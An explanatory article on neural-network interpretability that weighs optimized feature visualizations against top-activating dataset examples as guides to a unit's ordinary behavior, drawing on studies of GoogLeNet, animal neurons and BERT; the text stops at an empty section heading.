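# Do the inputs that activate a unit most describe its ordinary behavior?

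## Units, extreme inputs and ordinary behavior

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing layer after layer of intermediate numbers. Training sets the weights that connect one layer to the next, but nobody decides in advance what any intermediate number will stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards, often one number at a time, and a common method is to look at the inputs that make the number largest. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly at edges in certain orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) start from that experiment in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, their survey of how researchers look for the "preferred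 stimuli" of artificial networks.

### What counts as a unit

A *unit* is any single number, inside a network or at its output, that someone wants to explain. Its *activation*, written $f(x)$, is its value on the input $x$. Four kinds of unit come up often.

Convolutional image networks slide the same small detector across the whole picture. A neuron is that detector at one position, and it gives a single number for the patch it covers. A well-studied example is 3b:379 in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), a network that sorts photographs into categories. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that 3b:379 responds to curves of one orientation and fires less as the curve turns away from that orientation.

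A channel is the same detector applied at every position. Georgia Tech's deep learning course, *CS 4803 / 7643*, gives the example of a layer with 128 channels on a 13 by 13 grid of positions, where each channel produces 169 numbers per image. Researchers usually average these into one number, as Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did for their experiments with human participants in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A strong response in one corner and a faint response everywhere can have the same average.

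A classifier's output layer has one class unit per category. CaffeNet, another image classifier, has 1,000 of them, including one that scores how much the picture looks like a bell pepper. A last step, the softmax, turns these scores $z_k$ into probabilities $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which add up to one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, prefer to use the raw score rather than the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes unlikely, which need not make the picture look more like a bell pepper. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, read their class units, such as "ladybug", before the softmax for the same reason.

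Dictionary features are units that researchers add to a network after training it. The motive is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of a few active features out of a very large stock. Let $a$ be the list of activations in the layer. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe, an encoder computes each feature as $f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot a + b_i)$, where ReLU replaces negative values by zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the layer as $\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$. Training minimizes

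$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|.$$

The left term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the right term penalizes activity, so most features are exactly zero on any given input. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Templeton and colleagues extracted up to about 34 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). One of these features reaches its highest values almost exclusively on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

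### The distribution of a unit's activations

A unit's *activation distribution* is the histogram of its activation $f(x)$ over every item in a dataset. Its *ordinary behavior* is how its activation varies over inputs drawn from the data the network normally processes, including moderate and low values. This covers the whole histogram and which inputs fall where in it.

Cammarata and colleagues plotted the values of neuron 3b:379 before the ReLU step. The mean is about −200, and the neuron fires, meaning its value is above zero, in only 11% of cases. Above zero, the frequencies fall off exponentially. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, likewise found a single hump that tapers smoothly, with no separate bump of very strong responses. Dictionary features can fire far less often. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue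 of them, lists one that promotes the word "curves" and fires on 0.008% of tokens, or about 250 in a sample of 3.1 million.

Raw activations have no common scale. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic explanations for dictionary features, treats a feature as active if its maximum activation exceeds 0.1 in the language model Pythia-160M, but uses a threshold of 100 for Apertus-8B. Ranks are easier to compare. An input's *activation percentile* is the percentage of items in the dataset that activate the unit less strongly than that input does.

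The images usually shown for a unit are at the extreme top of that scale. The top nine images out of a million make up 0.0009% of the data, and all lie above the 99.999th percentile. By comparison, 10,000 images lie above the 99th percentile and 150,000 above the 85th.

An input can rank near the top and still have an activation far below the maximum, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a unit fires on 11% of a million inputs, as 3b:379 roughly does, and its tail is exactly exponential, so that the share of inputs with an activation above $t$ is $0.11\,e^{-t/s}$ for some scale $s$. The strongest input then sits near $s \ln 110{,}000 \approx 11.6\,s$, while the 99th percentile sits at $s \ln 11 \approx 2.4\,s$, about a fifth of the maximum. Of the 110,000 inputs that activate the unit, some 330 reach half the maximum and about 33 reach 70% of it. Nearly all activations of a unit with this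 kind of tail are therefore weak, though real tails will deviate from the exponential.

### Two ways to find an extreme

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues reasoned that the input pattern that activates a unit most could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". They named two ways to get such a pattern.

A simple way to find the inputs that activate a unit most is to record its activation on every item in a dataset and keep the top $k$, called *natural exemplars*. Erhan and colleagues already noted that this leaves open how many items to keep and how to work out what they have in common. For images, researchers usually keep nine. Borowski and colleagues drew the strongly activating photographs for their main experiment from the top 110 of 50,000 (0.22%), so that different participants could see different sets.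 For dictionary features in language models, the items are stretches of text, and another language model often reads them and writes a label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* gives that model the ten highest-activating sentences, while a labelling method that *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses for comparison stores the top 1,000 texts for a feature and samples 15 of them at random. Some researchers also look at the least activating inputs, as in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which runs 1.2 million photographs through a computer model of neurons in the monkey visual cortex and keeps both extremes.

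The other way is to construct the input. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that nothing obliges one to stay within the dataset, and posed the search as an optimization problem:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} f(x).$$

$x^*$ is the input that activates the unit most among all inputs of a fixed overall size $\rho$. They called the technique activation maximization. The result is an *optimized input*, which researchers also call a feature visualization when it is an image. Without the limit on size, there might be no maximum. A unit in the first layer, for example, computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so multiplying a good image by ten would multiply that sum by ten. With the limit, the best input for such a unit is a scaled copy of its weights.

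Deeper in the network no formula gives the answer, and one has to climb towards it by gradient ascent:

1. Freeze the weights of the network, so that only the input can change.
2. Start from noise. Erhan and colleagues gave every pixel a random value between 0 and 1, in images of 28 by 28 pixels for a network trained on handwritten digits and 12 by 12 for one trained on patches of photographs.
3. Run the image through the network and read off $f(x)$.
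4. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient $\partial f/\partial x$. It has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
5. Change all the pixels at once by a small step in that direction: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,\partial f/\partial x_t$. The step size $\varepsilon$ is a matter of trial and error.
6. Rescale the image to the size $\rho$, which Erhan and colleagues set to the average in the dataset.
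7. Go back to step 3, and stop when the activation hardly increases any more.

This is also how networks are trained, except that training adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed. The method needs an input that can change by tiny amounts. Pixels can change this way but words can't, which is one reason optimized inputs are mostly images. Ascent is also only guaranteed to reach a local peak, a point from which every small step lowers the unit's activation. Erhan and colleagues therefore started from nine different noise images per unit and kept the best result. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, though this stopped being true when they moved from patches of 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20.

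The core of the procedure has changed little. Zhu and Cangelosi run 1,000 steps per image, and Zimmermann and colleagues at least 2,500. Later researchers mostly added regularization, meaning constraints that keep the image from turning into noise. Zimmermann and colleagues also tuned their procedure so that each optimized image activated its unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Such an image lies at or past the right-hand edge of the histogram, where percentiles can no longer distinguish one activation from another.

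Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), who propose a replacement in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that most current work on vision models still relies on both approaches, top-$k$ retrieval and regularized optimization.

### Three questions about a unit

People who look at a grid of the nine striking images that activate a unit most tend to feel that they have learned what activates it most, what it does on a typical input, and which part of an input causes its response. Much of the disagreement over extreme inputs comes from confusing these three questions.

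Only the question of what drives the unit hardest is about the maximum of $f$. Predicting what the unit will do on a typical input means estimating $f(x)$ for an $x$ drawn from ordinary data. Finding what causes an activation means starting from one input and working out which changes to it would change the activation. *Feature Visualization* treats this last problem as a separate line of research, called attribution.

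A function's maximum constrains the rest of the function very little. A second unit could match the idealized curve detector from the calculation above but also respond to fur, though never at more than 70% of the maximum. Only about 33 inputs in a million exceed that level, so both units would have the same top nine photographs. The highest peak that gradient ascent could find would also be the same. Yet fur might cause most of the second unit's firings. Borowski and colleagues mention this worry about optimized images, which could miss features that only bring a unit to 70% of its maximum. The example shows that the worry applies equally to natural exemplars.

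Inferring a unit's ordinary behavior from the inputs that activate it most requires a further assumption. As Cammarata and colleagues describe it, people who see an optimized image tend to imagine that the unit fires strongly for similar inputs and gradually less as the similarity fades. This may be true of many units, but it is a claim about the middle of the distribution, so one has to look there to check it.

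It is also hard to tell from photographs what causes a unit to fire, because certain things often appear together in them. Many of the images that make 3b:379 fire most strongly show clocks, and a person who saw only those could easily take it for a clock detector. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top photographs would presumably show birds, so a viewer might think the unit responds to beaks, claws or blue sky. Optimized images are less prone to this confusion because the optimization works only through changes that raise the activation. But they show what causes the unit to respond to a synthetic image, which may not be what causes it to respond to photographs.

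A theory can also predict a unit's activity well without identifying what causes it. Someone who thinks a unit detects clocks, when it actually responds to curves, will be right about most clocks but wrong about the rim of a plate. If nearly every curve in a dataset belonged to a clock, the mistaken theory would predict the unit's activity almost perfectly. Conversely, someone who has correctly traced one response to a curved edge may still not know how often the unit fires, or how strongly it responds to a bent line or a corner.

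There are three positions on which inputs best explain a unit's ordinary behavior. Some favor inputs optimized to activate the unit, arguing that optimization isolates what drives the unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Others prefer real examples because, they say, ordinary behavior is by definition behavior on real data. Critics of both hold that extreme inputs are not enough, whether optimized or real, and that an explanation has to include inputs from the whole range of activations.

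## The case for inputs made by optimization

The best-known argument for optimized inputs comes from *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Synthesizing an image takes more work than searching a dataset, but they argue that it is worthwhile because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

### Causes and companions

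"Feature Visualization" supports the claim with four units from one layer of GoogLeNet, showing photographs from the dataset beside an optimized image for each unit. The photographs for one unit suggest that it detects baseballs, but the optimized image suggests stripes. For another unit, the photographs suggest animal faces and the optimized image suggests snouts. The photographs suggest clouds for the third unit and buildings for the fourth, while the optimized images suggest fluffiness and sky.

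Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Baseballs are white and round as well as striped, and often lie on grass, so photographs of them don't show which of these properties matters to the unit.
2. Gradient ascent starts from noise, which has none of these properties, and a property with no effect on the activation gets no push, however often it accompanies the stripes in photographs.
3. A pattern in the finished image is therefore there because it raised the activation.
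4. Whatever raises the activation in a synthetic image also raises it in photographs.

*What is Missing?* (2026) writes the method in the notation of causal models, as the intervention $do(x := \tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is the input that maximizes a chosen neuron's activation. Showing the network a photograph is also an intervention on the input, and the photograph as a whole certainly causes the response. But a photograph's properties all arrive together, whereas gradient ascent can change an object's stripes without changing its roundness.

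The last premise, about photographs, is the most open to doubt. Olah and colleagues don't state it in this form, but they need something like it, since their abstract describes optimized images as "idealized examples" of what the network detects. If that is right, ordinary inputs that activate the unit should contain weaker or messier versions of the same pattern, but gradient ascent doesn't guarantee that they do.

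### Gaps in the data and combinations of units

A dataset search can only return what is in the dataset. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the causal argument almost word for word and add that neurons often respond to concepts that natural images don't fully represent. They also doubt that a set of strongly activating photographs will give a coherent summary of a neuron.

A unit's highest possible activation can be far above the highest that any image in a dataset produces. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, tested a search method on 100 random units in each of four layers of CaffeNet. Most of the images it produced activated the target unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs. For the class unit "honeycomb", the synthesized image reached about 1.4 times the activation of the best photograph.

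Inputs that never turn up in the data are, by definition, not part of a unit's ordinary behavior. They matter more to someone who wants to know what the network will do when the data change. *Feature Visualization* also says that methods that rely on a dataset may help less in understanding how the model will behave on different data.

Optimization can also target several units at once, for example by maximizing the sum of two units' activations or by changing an existing image so that a second unit also fires. When Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, they got a black and white version of the mosaic. They also optimized images for random combinations of neurons, which often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons did. A dataset search can also rank photographs by summed activations, but it may find few that contain both features,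 and it can't alter a photograph to test the effect.

### Why plain ascent gives noise

Gradient ascent without constraints rarely gives a clear picture of stripes or snouts. Olah and colleagues call the usual result a "neural network optical illusion," a fine, meaningless texture that still activates the unit strongly. If the ascent runs long enough, some of what the unit actually detects also appears, but the texture dominates.

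The noise comes partly from how networks shrink images. Many layers move their detector two pixels at a time instead of one. If the detector is three pixels wide, every second pixel falls under two of its positions and the pixels in between fall under only one. When the gradient passes back through the network, the pixels covered twice receive it from two positions, which creates a checkerboard pattern whatever the image contains. Each further layer that moves its detector this way adds another pattern. Olah and colleagues think this effect is important but say they don't fully understand the noise.

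A second factor, according to Zhu and Cangelosi, is that natural images consist mostly of gradual changes in brightness, while networks are sensitive to small changes at the finest scale. The same sensitivity makes adversarial examples possible. These are images that a classifier gets wrong because of alterations too slight for a person to notice.

The noise is a problem for the causal argument because it does cause the response. Optimization added it because it raised the activation. The argument therefore has to identify causes that also operate in photographs. Olah and colleagues accept this, describing the patterns as a kind of cheating that finds "ways to activate neurons that don't occur in real life". They conclude that anyone who wants to understand how models work in real life has to get past them.

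### From no constraint to dataset search

All the remedies restrict the images that ascent can reach. The most direct one penalizes fine detail by replacing the objective $f(x)$ with $f(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$, where the total variation $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image a little after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken genuine fine detail such as edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces this side effect slightly.

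With random transformations, the researcher instead shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so that optimization strengthens only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. A texture that depends on the exact pixel grid loses its effect when it moves by one pixel, but a snout is still recognizable. Most images in *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels and then up to 8 more, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%.

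A learned prior is a much stronger constraint. A second network, the generator $G$, has learned from real photographs to turn a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. Ascent adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels to maximize $f(G(z))$, so it can only reach images that the generator can make. This gives the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the unit and which from the generator.

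Olah and colleagues also change the direction of ascent. They describe the image as a sum of waves, scale the waves so that coarse and fine ones carry equal energy, and adjust these scaled waves at each step. In principle this changes the path of the ascent but not the location of the peaks. They can't tell whether it only speeds up the optimization or also leads it to different peaks.

They arrange the methods along a spectrum from no constraint at one end to dataset search at the other, with frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors in between. Dataset search is in effect optimization under the strictest constraint, because the result must be an existing photograph. Weakly constrained images avoid misleading correlations but have less to do with how the network works in real use. Stronger constraints make the images look realistic but can bring the misleading correlations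 back.

A toy calculation shows how both things can follow from the same constraint. Describe an image by three numbers: the strength of its stripes $s$, of a ball $b$ and of a fine noise pattern $h$. The unit computes $f = s + 2h$, so it ignores the ball. In photographs, $s$ and $b$ both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because stripes usually come on balls, while $h$ is independent of both and has a variance of only 0.01. Now maximize

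$$f(x) - \tfrac12\, x^\top C^{-1} x,$$

where the matrix $C$ says which images count as plausible. Setting the gradient to zero gives $x^* = C w$, with $w = (1, 0, 2)$ for the unit's weights on stripes, ball and noise.

| Constraint | Choice of $C$ | Stripes | Ball | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size only | all variances 1, no correlations | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Penalty on fine detail | variance of the noise set to 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
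| Full prior | variances and correlations of real photographs | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

With a limit on size alone, noise dominates the optimized image. The full prior removes the noise but adds a ball almost as strong as the stripes, even though the unit doesn't respond to balls. The penalty on fine detail works only because the stripes in this example are coarser than the noise. If they were equally fine, the penalty would shrink both by the same factor, and the noise would again be twice as strong as the stripes. Real units are not linear, so this is only a sketch, but it suggests that an intermediate constraint works when the artifacts differ from the real feature in a way one can specify beforehand.

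Olah and colleagues use optimized images together with dataset examples, which they use to check the predictions that the optimized images suggest. They say dataset examples have "a big advantage" because one can look across the whole range of activations, while optimization generally gives one extremely positive example and perhaps one very negative one. For the unit that might detect buildings or sky, they show photographs with minimum, slightly negative, slightly positive and maximum activation between the two optimized extremes. They also have a way of making several different optimized images for one unit. They write that feature visualization by itself will "never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

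### Synthetic images shown to animals

In 2019 three groups of neuroscientists tested whether synthesized images activate real neurons. If the method only exploited quirks of artificial networks, the images should have produced little response in animals' neurons.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, showed 5,000 photographs to each of five mice while recording from more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. They trained a convolutional network to predict the responses, then ran gradient ascent on the model overnight to produce an optimized image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. On the following days they showed these images to the same mice. In one mouse they compared the optimized images with the best patches from 5,000 new photographs, matched for size, position and contrast. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more strongly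 to the optimized image, and the difference was statistically significant for 52. Another 11 responded significantly more strongly to the photograph.

*Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used a network model to create images that raised activity at sites in monkey V4, an intermediate visual area, above naturally occurring levels. The paper calls this control over the neurons "not yet perfect".

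Ponce and colleagues optimized images using a monkey neuron's recorded responses instead of a model of the neuron. They started with 40 synthetic textures, kept the 10 that made the neuron fire most, made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the image generator's input codes, and repeated this for up to 250 generations. Firing rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. In 25 of them, the strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in all but one. They consider the synthetic image useful even in that case, because it shows the features that drove the neuron "stripped of incidental information".

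These results are good evidence that optimization can find very strong stimuli and that stimuli optimized on a model are also strong in a brain. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary responses. In the model neurons that Walker and colleagues examined, only 1.6% of natural images produced more than half the activation of the optimized image, and only 0.04% produced more than three quarters. Nearly all of these neurons' responses to natural images therefore fall in the lower half of their range.

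In a side experiment, they also computed each neuron's linear receptive field, the single template that best predicts its responses assuming the neuron just adds up weighted pixels. The optimized image usually drove the neuron harder than this template did. But when they scored natural images by how closely they matched each of the two, the receptive field predicted the neuron's responses better. The image that excited a neuron most was therefore the worse guide to its ordinary responses, at least under this simple kind of matching. However, the best natural patches looked strikingly like the optimized images, so patterns like the preferred ones do occur in natural scenes.

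Ponce and colleagues came closest to testing whether the optimum predicts responses to other images. After an experiment, they used an image classifier, AlexNet, to rank natural photographs by similarity to the synthetic image, and showed the monkey the ten nearest, ten from the middle and ten from the far end. The nearest photographs drew the strongest responses. That supports the idea that responses to ordinary images weaken with distance from the optimum, though three group averages can't show how well one could predict the response to a single photograph.

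Later work has also examined responses to images around the optimum. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, optimized images for monkey neurons and then moved away from the result along different axes of the image generator. After successful runs, 342 of 660 axes significantly affected the firing rate, and the response followed a bell-shaped curve along 52% of those 342. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) extends the mouse experiments from a single optimum to neurons' invariances, the changes in an image that leave the response high. Optimization can also target a response other than the maximum. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019), the researchers adjusted noise images until a model predicted that a cell would fire at a level chosen in advance.

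Wang and Ponce also showed how much a learned prior can contribute to the resulting image. They ran the search for each neuron with two generators, one that tends to make textures and one that makes photorealistic objects. For one site in the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. The site responded about equally to both. The images shared a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second, but a researcher who saw only that image might have concluded that the site detects birds. Using two priors is a sensible check, since a pattern that appears with both is less likely to come from either generator. However, the agreement was modest. On a measure of visual similarity, pairs of images averaged 0.414 for the same neuron and 0.397 for different neurons.

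### Defenders in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the method and have extended it beyond single neurons. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the dictionary features of an image model, with a total variation penalty and random transformations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a newer constraint called MACO to make one image for all the neurons that contribute to a decision.

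*Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the recipe of Olah and colleagues to concept activation vectors, directions in a layer's activations that are meant to represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". Some vectors came from a classifier and others from segmentation, which marks out the object itself. The optimized images for the classifier vectors contained more background, such as water around boats and grass around horses. By the causal argument, the water is there because the supposed boat direction responds to water. Real examples for these vectors showed the same pattern.

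Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) offer a more critical defense in *VITAL*. They consider feature visualization a powerful tool but find that the usual methods give repetitive patterns and irrelevant features on modern networks. For a unit inside the network, they therefore collect the real image patches that activate it most and record the activations these patches produce in earlier layers. They then optimize a synthetic image to match the distribution of those activations, rather than to maximize the unit's activation. To do this, they sort both sets of values and reduce the differences between values of equal rank. An image that repeats the same eye thirty times scores badly because it produces too many high values.

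This brings the problem of correlations back, as Görgün and colleagues recognize. If most animals in the reference patches stand on grass, matching the patches will encourage grass in the optimized image. They address this by weighting each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. Gradient ascent was supposed to identify what causes the unit to activate, but that now depends partly on a separate attribution method, and the result is only as reliable as the scores.

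In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized inputs to TRIBE v2, a network that predicts, from video, the activity a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. They argue that when a learned image generator serves as the prior, a face-shaped result may come from what the generator learned about faces rather than from what TRIBE v2 learned, so they used only mild constraints. For each of seven brain regions, they maximized the average predicted activity in the region minus the average elsewhere, because maximizing activity in the region alone tended to give images that drove many regions at once. For the fusiform face area, which responds preferentially to faces, all five starting points led to images with facial features. For a region that responds to places, they got only parallel lines, which they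 declined to interpret.

The best image for the face area reached a predicted activity of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a face photograph. The comparison uses only one photograph, and both values are a model's predictions, since nobody showed the images to a person in a scanner. Bladon and Bent call such images adversarial super-stimuli rather than typical examples, and warn against using them to infer what a region "really encodes".

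They also found that the clearest face their procedure produced did not have the highest activation, and they used it in their main figure in place of another result. A color version scored slightly higher than the grayscale one, at 0.343, but partly because of a fine overlay of adversarial texture. They recommend choosing representative images by eye from several runs instead of taking the maximum. A person knows what to look for in a region that neuroscientists have long associated with faces, but with an unfamiliar unit, choosing the image that looks most meaningful could favor whatever the viewer already expects to see.

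## The case for real examples from a dataset

Anyone who ranks the same dataset gets the same top nine photographs for a unit, so there is no need to choose between runs. But the main argument for real examples is that people use networks on real photographs and real text, so an explanation should help them understand how a network handles those inputs.

### Natural inputs for natural behavior

Borowski and colleagues included photographs in their experiments only as a baseline that a good visualization method should beat. But participants were better at picking which of two new photographs activated a unit more strongly after seeing natural photographs (92% correct) than after seeing optimized images (82%). In their discussion, they ask whether natural images may be all you need.

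The natural exemplars arguably had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to tell people how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reply if the question is about ordinary behavior, but a weaker one for someone who worries about inputs unlike anything in the dataset.

Using real examples also avoids the doubtful inference from how a unit responds to synthetic images to how it responds to photographs. If a photograph of a snout strongly activates a unit, we have directly observed how the unit behaves on a photograph.

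Using real examples also avoids having to tune a regularizer, the penalty that makes synthetic images look more natural. Borowski and colleagues mention the criticism that researchers over-engineer their methods to make synthetic images look interpretable. If bad synthetic images have to be made more like photographs, researchers might as well use photographs. A dataset search still involves choices, such as which dataset to use and how many items to keep.

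People also seem to find photographs easier to interpret. When participants answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with optimized images, and they were more often highly certain. A few called the optimized images exhausting to understand.

Dataset search works equally well for text, where gradient ascent can't take small steps. Researchers can optimize a prompt by swapping words instead, but *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that this takes a separate search for every unit, while a single pass through a dataset finds examples for thousands of units at once. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes a newer method of optimizing prompts that needs about 80 seconds per run on one graphics processor. At that rate, one run for each feature in a dictionary of 16,000 would take about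 fifteen days. Optimization takes less computation than dataset search for someone who wants to study only a few units.

The same pass through the dataset also gives access to moderate and weak responses, the advantage that Olah and colleagues concede to dataset examples.

### Casper's challenge

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used optimized images to suggest that one unit responds to cats, foxes and cars, then checked this against photographs from the dataset. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, asked why researchers shouldn't just use the photographs, and cited the results of Borowski and colleagues in support.

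A commenter replied that *Feature Visualization* already answers this with its comparisons of photographs and optimized images, such as the animal faces and the snouts. Casper accepted that optimized images can add to exemplars. He had never heard anyone claim that optimized images were simply better, only that people should use both, and he thought this made a good case for each. But he wanted more rigorous tests on tasks and less reliance on intuition. The commenter's examples don't meet that demand, because they show that optimized images suggest a narrower reading, but not that this reading predicts the unit's responses better.

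Casper also thinks interpretability should look beyond familiar inputs. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), he said interpretability tools could help find dangerous behavior on very anomalous inputs. One example is a Trojan, a weakness that someone plants in a network by tampering with its training data. A search through ordinary data would probably miss the input that triggers it.

### Correlated content

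A unit's top photographs can leave it unclear which of their shared properties the unit responds to, as with the baseballs and their stripes. Text has the same problem. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a concept correlated with the language of the text, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature responds to the concept or the language.

A large dataset sometimes contains an unusual example that helps to decide between two explanations of a unit. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the optimized image looked like the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to faces. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly responds to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a texture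 and color similar to dog fur. Because a spoon has no face, this photograph helps to rule out faces, much as an experiment would.

As with curves and clocks, confusing fur with faces does little harm to predictions as long as the two nearly always occur together. The confusion is a serious problem for finding causes, but optimized images may not help much more in practice. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found that they supported causal understanding only about as well as natural examples did.

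Both replies hold only if the dataset contains something like the spoon, and if things that occur together in the dataset also occur together in the data the network will process.

### The BERT study

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meaningful units in BERT, a language model from Google. They found plenty, but the meanings changed when they switched to another dataset. They used four collections of English sentences, 624,712 in total:

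| Dataset | Source | Sentences | Some patterns in the top sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | relationship advice, nested quotes, programming |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | war history, population statistics, etymology |
| Wikipedia | random subset of the English edition | 203,736 | Olympic facts, school districts, legalese |
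| Toronto BookCorpus | online novels | 198,085 | flirtation, quoted speech, medieval Europe |

BERT's input begins with a special marker, and researchers often treat the final layer's activations at that marker as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted each of these 768 activations as a neuron. For a given neuron, they ranked the sentences in each dataset by activation and kept the top ten.

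In the Quora data, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In QNLI, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. The three lists have nothing obvious in common, though any one of them alone would look like good evidence of what the neuron detects.

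To find out how typical this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators note any property that several sentences in each list of ten shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. The lists came from 25 randomly selected neurons, 33 random directions (sums of all 768 activations with random weights) and 29 random draws of sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a list came from, but not whether it was a top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws.

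The patterns in the top-ten lists were therefore mostly real. But they often changed with the dataset, and a neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The sample was only five to eight neuron lists per dataset, though the difference from random draws was large. Random directions also did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten is weak evidence that a neuron has any special role.

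### Why the meanings changed

One explanation is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English. If a sentence's 768 activations are treated as coordinates, the four datasets occupy largely separate regions of the space, and a linear classifier can predict with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The sentences that activate neuron 221 most are in a different region for each dataset.

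That doesn't explain why the top ten sentences should share a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that they do because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far edge of a dataset may belong to one small cluster, and a viewer may then mistake the cluster's topic for the neuron's meaning. If so, the top ten should lie about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbors in the dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between these two sets of distances averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not in QNLI or Wikipedia separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from such clusters, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from such low scores.

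Some patterns probably came from the annotators themselves. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6.

Some of what these neurons encode does carry over between datasets, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences into five groups, from a neuron's lowest activations to its highest, and checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For about 1.6% of pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. These trends appeared across the whole range of activations and would have been hard to spot in the top ten.

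Pooling the datasets and taking the top ten overall would often hide the disagreement between them. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top-ten lists from two datasets, the ranges of activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence in one list activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other, so the combined top ten would have come entirely from one dataset.

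### Dataset dependence after BERT

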